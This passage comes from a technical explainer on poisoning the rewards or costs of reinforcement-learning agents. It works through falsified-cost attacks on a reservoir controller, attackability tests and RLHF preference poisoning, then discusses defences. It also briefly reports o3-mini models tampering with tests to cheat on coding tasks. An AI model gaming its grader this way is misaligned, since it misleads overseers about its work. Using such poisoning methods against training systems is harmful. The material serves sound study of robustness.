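Let x list the changes to the target actions' costs, one for each controlled state. If Hx < 0, these changes lower every threshold in the uncontrolled states. By scaling up x enough, the attacker can push all those thresholds below the true costs, whatever those costs are. He then raises the costs of the non-target actions in the controlled states until the inequalities there hold too. This doesn't affect the inequalities in the uncontrolled states, because V depends only on the costs of the target actions.

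With S states, S′ of them controlled, and A actions, H has (A − 1)(S − S′) rows. The paper gives A(S − S′) − S′, but that would be zero in its own example, where H has one row. In that example, the attacker controls the full and medium levels and wants the valve shut at the full level and open at the other two. The only alternative action at a level the attacker doesn't control is shutting the valve at the minimum level, and H is (−0.59, −0.48). Raising either falsified cost makes that alternative less attractive.

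Huang and Zhu add that control of the full level alone is enough. Calculating H for each level in turn shows that the medium level is also enough, but the minimum level isn't:

| Only level controlled | Entries of H | Success guaranteed for any true costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −2.08 and −0.59 | Yes |
| Medium | −0.67 and −0.48 | Yes |
| Minimum | −1.87 and 2.27 | No |

Starting from the reservoir's true costs, an attacker has to change only the cost of opening the valve at the full level. Under the target policy, V is 150 at the full level, 2.38 at the medium level and 0 at the minimum. Shutting the valve at the medium or minimum level already costs more than following the target policy. Only the inequality for opening the valve at the full level fails, because the true cost is −5 and the threshold is 150 − 0.8 × (0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 2.38) = 112.67. Raising the cost to 113 satisfies this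 inequality.

The agent then keeps the valve shut when the reservoir is full. At the minimum level, where the attacker changed nothing, it also switches from shutting the valve to opening it, because a full reservoir now appears to cost at least 150 and shutting the valve would let the water rise towards that state.

An attacker can cause an overflow by falsifying only the costs at the medium level. If he reports a cost of 167 for opening the valve at the medium level and 73 for shutting it, the agent prefers to stay at the full level, at a cost of 30 per step, rather than risk dropping to the medium level.

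At the minimum level, the two entries of H have opposite signs, so any change that lowers one threshold raises the other. The false cost of opening the valve at the minimum level must exceed 63.04 to stop the agent from opening it on a full reservoir, but must stay below 33.70 to stop the agent from shutting it at the medium level, so no false cost can do both. Gordan's theorem provides a general test for larger systems. Either some x satisfies Hx < 0, or some weighted sum of the rows of H, with non-negative weights that aren't all zero, equals zero. In the second case, there are true costs for which the attack is impossible.

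### Policies that no false cost can induce

The cost table has a separate entry for every state and action, so an attacker who controls every entry can induce any policy. This is not true in linear-quadratic control, a standard model for steering machines such as vehicles. Huang and Zhu (2022) showed in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* that an attacker cannot induce some policies in this model, however they falsify the cost parameters.

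In this model, the state x and the control u are lists of continuous quantities, such as positions, velocities and forces. The next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, and the cost of each step is

xᵀDx + dᵀx + r + uᵀEu

The matrix D penalises deviations in the state and E penalises control effort. The state penalty cannot be negative, and the control penalty must be positive for any nonzero control. The attacker can choose D, E, d and r, but the false cost must stay quadratic and meet these conditions. The optimal policy has the form u = Kx + k.

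A system with one state variable and one control shows why this matters. If the next state is ax + bu plus noise, the optimal K is −βabP / (E + βb²P), where P is a non-negative number that depends on the costs. This policy multiplies the state at each step by a + bK = aE / (E + βb²P), which lies between 0 and a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, K must therefore be greater than −0.5 and at most 0. A policy with K = 0.3 would still be stable, since it multiplies the state by 0.8 at each step. But it uses control effort to slow the system's return to rest, which is not optimal under any cost of the permitted form.

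For larger systems, Huang and Zhu give necessary and sufficient conditions for a stable policy to be optimal under some permitted cost. They build on inverse optimal control, where Rudolf Kalman had asked the same question about continuous-time systems. Ma and colleagues faced the same restriction with stored data, because their agent fits a quadratic cost to whatever numbers it receives. They ensured that their target was achievable by computing it from the attacker's own quadratic cost. Restrictions on the form of the rewards matter in other models too, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features.

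The restriction in linear-quadratic control applies to K, which determines how the system responds to deviations, but not to k, which shifts the point where it settles. If some permitted cost makes K optimal, the attacker can obtain any k by choosing d. In Huang and Zhu's example, a simulated vehicle should come to rest at the origin, but the attacker wants it to stop at a dangerous position, (1, 0, −1). The target policy keeps the optimal K and changes only k. Falsifying the costs in 400 stored records by 2.3 per cent overall was enough to make the agent learn a policy close to the target.

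## What the results say about corrupted rewards and larger learning systems

### Faults that work like attacks

Huang and Zhu's theorems describe what the agent learns from a table of false costs, regardless of the attacker's intentions. They therefore apply equally to a faulty sensor or to a grading program that makes the same mistake every time. A broken gauge that always reports a cost of −20 for shutting the valve on a full reservoir does the same harm as an attacker who sends that number.

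In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu say that intent separates their work from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied accidental errors. In one of the earlier paper's examples, a real agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. In another, an imaginary house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In the 2017 paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. Because this function is fixed, the errors are consistent in Huang and Zhu's sense.

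Huang and Zhu calculate what one algorithm, Q-learning, learns from a given set of false costs. Everitt and colleagues ask whether any agent could do well if it sees only the corrupted rewards. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true rewards. They prove that if the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

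The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theoretical limits relevant to AI safety, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list this theorem as proved.

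Huang and Zhu's robust region is an exception to this conclusion only because they assume a limit on the size of the errors. Everitt and colleagues considered and rejected that assumption because all their examples violate it. The formula for the region's radius shows that the assumption could not help in the shower example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1/(1 − β), so the radius, (1 − β) × largest gap / 2, is never more than one half. A sensor that reports 1 when the true reward is 0 therefore always puts the false rewards outside the region. Huang and Zhu's inequalities still apply there, but using them to determine what the agent learns requires knowing the false rewards.

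Everitt and colleagues instead limit the number of corrupt states, but this isn't enough by itself. In one family of environments, 100 states might be corrupt, and an agent can still lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 per step even if it knows that at most two of them are. Such an agent treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one, but it still settles on whichever state looks best, which may be corrupt.

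Their main remedy is richer feedback. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so no other observation can contradict a false reward. If the robot could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth, the short circuit wouldn't affect the answer. When at most q states give the agent corrupted information, it can learn all the true rewards if it learns about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, since most of those reports must be correct. This works well for faults tied to particular places, but an intruder on the communication line can falsify the reports from every state, so the agent can no longer trust the majority.

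When richer feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This guarantee requires many states with high true rewards and an agent that can stay in any state it chooses. They also give a version for more general environments, but it requires too much computation to run in practice.

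### When the total cost of an attack matters

An attacker who can report any cost for each state and action in a table can teach the agent any policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that this may be impossible in larger systems, where the agent doesn't store a separate value for each state and action. In their model, a linear Markov decision process, a list of features describes each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The agent trains for T episodes, and the attacker tries to keep the total size of all changes to the rewards small.

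They call an environment attackable for a target policy if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero.

A convex program finds the false rewards that make the target action better than every other action by the largest possible margin in every state the target policy visits. These rewards must be linear in the features, limited in size, and equal to the true rewards for the target actions. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest margin is positive. The rewards for the target actions must stay the same because a successful attack makes the agent take those actions almost all the time, so any lasting change to their rewards would use some of the attacker's budget in almost every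 episode. False rewards for other actions use the budget only when the agent tries those actions.

If the best margin is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust. The attacker's total cost must then grow in proportion to T, even against a standard algorithm with no special protection. For example, suppose an agent chooses among three driving speeds, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and estimates the reward as a single number multiplied by the speed. Whatever that number is, the middle speed can never look best. The slowest speed looks best only if the number is negative, but the true rewards for driving slowly show that it is positive, so the attacker would have to falsify those rewards throughout training.

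A table has no shared features, so the attacker can raise the cost of one action without affecting the estimated costs of the others. To teach the overflow policy in the reservoir example without changing any target action's cost, the attacker can report 101 instead of −5 for opening the valve at the full level and 7 instead of 0 for opening it at the minimum. Once the agent has learned the policy, it rarely takes either action, so the attacker rarely has to falsify a cost. If the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate, however, the total change to the reported costs still grows in proportion to training time. Huang and Zhu's result is compatible with intrinsic robustness because they put no limit on this total, let the attacker change the target actions' costs, and give every action its own entry in the table. With a table and a limit on each individual change, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues'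 program reproduces one of Zhang and colleagues' thresholds.

The researchers tested the program on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay horizontal instead of upright. A neural network first learned an approximately linear description of each task. The researchers collected 100 such descriptions for each verdict and trained agents under attack for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged success both by whether the attacker's total cost levelled off and by whether the agent learned the target behaviour.

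| Task | Predicted attackable: cost levelled off | Predicted attackable: target learned | Predicted robust: attack failed by cost | Predicted robust: attack failed by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The program was thus slightly less reliable when it predicted robustness, and wrongly predicting robustness is the more serious error for a defender. Its predictions also apply to the learned description of the task rather than the task itself. Because the learning is partly random, the program can classify the same task as attackable in one run and robust in another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold in the original environment.

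### Language models

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies a similar analysis to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Xu obtains the same bound on Q-values as Huang and Zhu, then shows that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if the best action in every state is unique, both for the original reward and for all rewards close enough to it. Where two actions tie for best, there is no robust region, and an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy. Xu argues that ties are common in language, because several wordings are often equally good, and that this explains why a small change to a reward model can abruptly change a language model's style.

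Ties do not explain every failure that Xu discusses. In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader could not detect test tampering. Models trained with a stronger grader that penalised tampering did not cheat. The weak grader's error was large and consistent, like the broken gauge's.

Entropy regularisation removes the abrupt changes in policy that can occur when actions tie in value. It adds a bonus of weight α for randomness, so the agent gives similar probabilities to actions of similar value. The drawback is that the agent sometimes chooses actions with lower estimated value. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the probabilities in any state change by at most ε / (2α(1 − β)), measured as half the sum of the absolute changes. With β = 0.8, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.25.

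Despite this smoothness, the agent can make large errors. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one action that leads to a good state and many that lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that randomises over actions in this way spends almost all its time in the corrupt state, however much randomness it uses.

Developers of language models more often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of response y, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses from the new model π. The best policy is

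π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Substituting this formula into the objective gives τ ln Z minus τ times the divergence of π from π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the unique optimum.

Now suppose that the false reward r̃ differs from r by at most ε for every response, and let Z̃ be the corresponding sum. Then

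ln π̃*(y) − ln π*(y) = [r̃(y) − r(y)]/τ − ln(Z̃/Z)

The first term on the right is at most ε/τ in size. Every term in Z changes by a factor between exp(−ε/τ) and exp(ε/τ), so the second term on the right is also at most ε/τ in size. So no log-probability changes by more than 2ε/τ, and there is no jump at ties.

How much protection this bound gives depends on the ratio of ε to τ. Suppose a model trained on the true reward would give a certain harmful response with probability one in a million, and a grader mistakenly adds 1 to that response's reward. With τ = 0.1, the response's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability becomes about 2 per cent. Halving the penalty to τ = 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰ and the probability to 99.8 per cent.

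Some developers skip the numerical reward and train directly on human comparisons between pairs of responses. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who reverses some of the labels in a dataset collected in advance for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The number of labels the attacker must reverse grows at least in proportion to how strongly the original data pull the model away from the target policy. Because the attacker can only reverse existing comparisons, some targets may be unreachable no matter how many labels he reverses. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack limited to a given number of reversals can succeed. In experiments on artificial data and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the arrangement of the comparisons strongly affected whether attacks worked. As with intrinsic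 robustness, part of the protection comes from the structure of the problem. The theory assumes that the model adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, which is much simpler than training a full language model.

Huang and Zhu's assumptions fail for language models in several ways. Their agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, far too many to store separately. A neural network must generalise between them, so a false reward for one response also changes the probabilities of others. The theorems describe only the limit of training, whereas developers stop long before the model reaches an exact optimum. Q-learning must also keep trying every action in every state, but a language model learns from the responses it produces. A grader's mistake about a response therefore has no direct effect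 until the model produces that response, which further training may make more likely. The bounds for exact optima show which errors could be dangerous, but they don't predict the result of a particular training run.

### Defences

Because the robust radius is proportional to the largest gap, designers can enlarge it by assigning much higher costs to bad actions. Raising the true cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir from 30 to 1,000 leaves the optimal policy unchanged and increases the radius for the overflow policy from 3.53 to about 100. This helps against an attacker who can change each cost by no more than a fixed amount. It does not help against a broken gauge that always reports −20, because the error grows with the true cost, from 50 to 1,020. It also does not widen the small gap at the minimum level, which reflects the real economics of the reservoir.

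Calculating the radius requires the true Q-values and the attacker's target, and a defender usually knows neither. Huang and Zhu point out that an attacker who knows the true costs can calculate the radius for several targets and choose an easier one. The defender can partly overcome this disadvantage by applying the bound to the observed Q-values. If no observed cost is wrong by more than (1 − β)/2 times the smallest gap in those values, the errors cannot have changed the optimal policy. This check requires a reliable limit on the errors, because falsified costs can themselves widen the observed gap. When the attacker reports −20 for shutting the valve on a full reservoir, the smallest gap rises from 3.82 to 6.95, which makes the deceived agent look more robust than one trained on the true costs.

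Authenticating the cost signal is a more direct defense against an intruder on the network. If the sender attaches a digital signature to each cost, together with the time, state and action, the agent can reject altered or replayed messages. But a signature only shows who sent a number, and the sender may have a broken gauge, a counterfeit GPS position or a mistaken grader. Protecting only the most dangerous state may also not be enough, because an attacker can cause an overflow by falsifying only the costs at the medium level.

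Another defence is to train for the worst case within a corruption budget. This approach is associated with Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, whose work Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues list among existing defences. Whether this defence helps depends on the form of the budget. Suppose the defender knows only that each true cost lies within δ of the observed one, and wants the policy with the lowest worst-case total cost. The worst case adds δ to the cost of every step under every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the agent learns what it would have learned without the defence.

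The defence becomes useful when the defender knows which costs are doubtful. If the only doubtful cost is that of shutting the valve on a full reservoir, and it could be wrong by up to 50, the agent treats a report of −20 as 30 and learns the optimal policy. The same caution can lead to a worse policy when the report is true. With the same allowance for opening the valve at the medium level, the agent treats a true report of −10 as 40 and keeps the valve shut there. Its true discounted cost from a full reservoir then rises from −26.61 to −0.16, which wipes out almost all the income from electricity.
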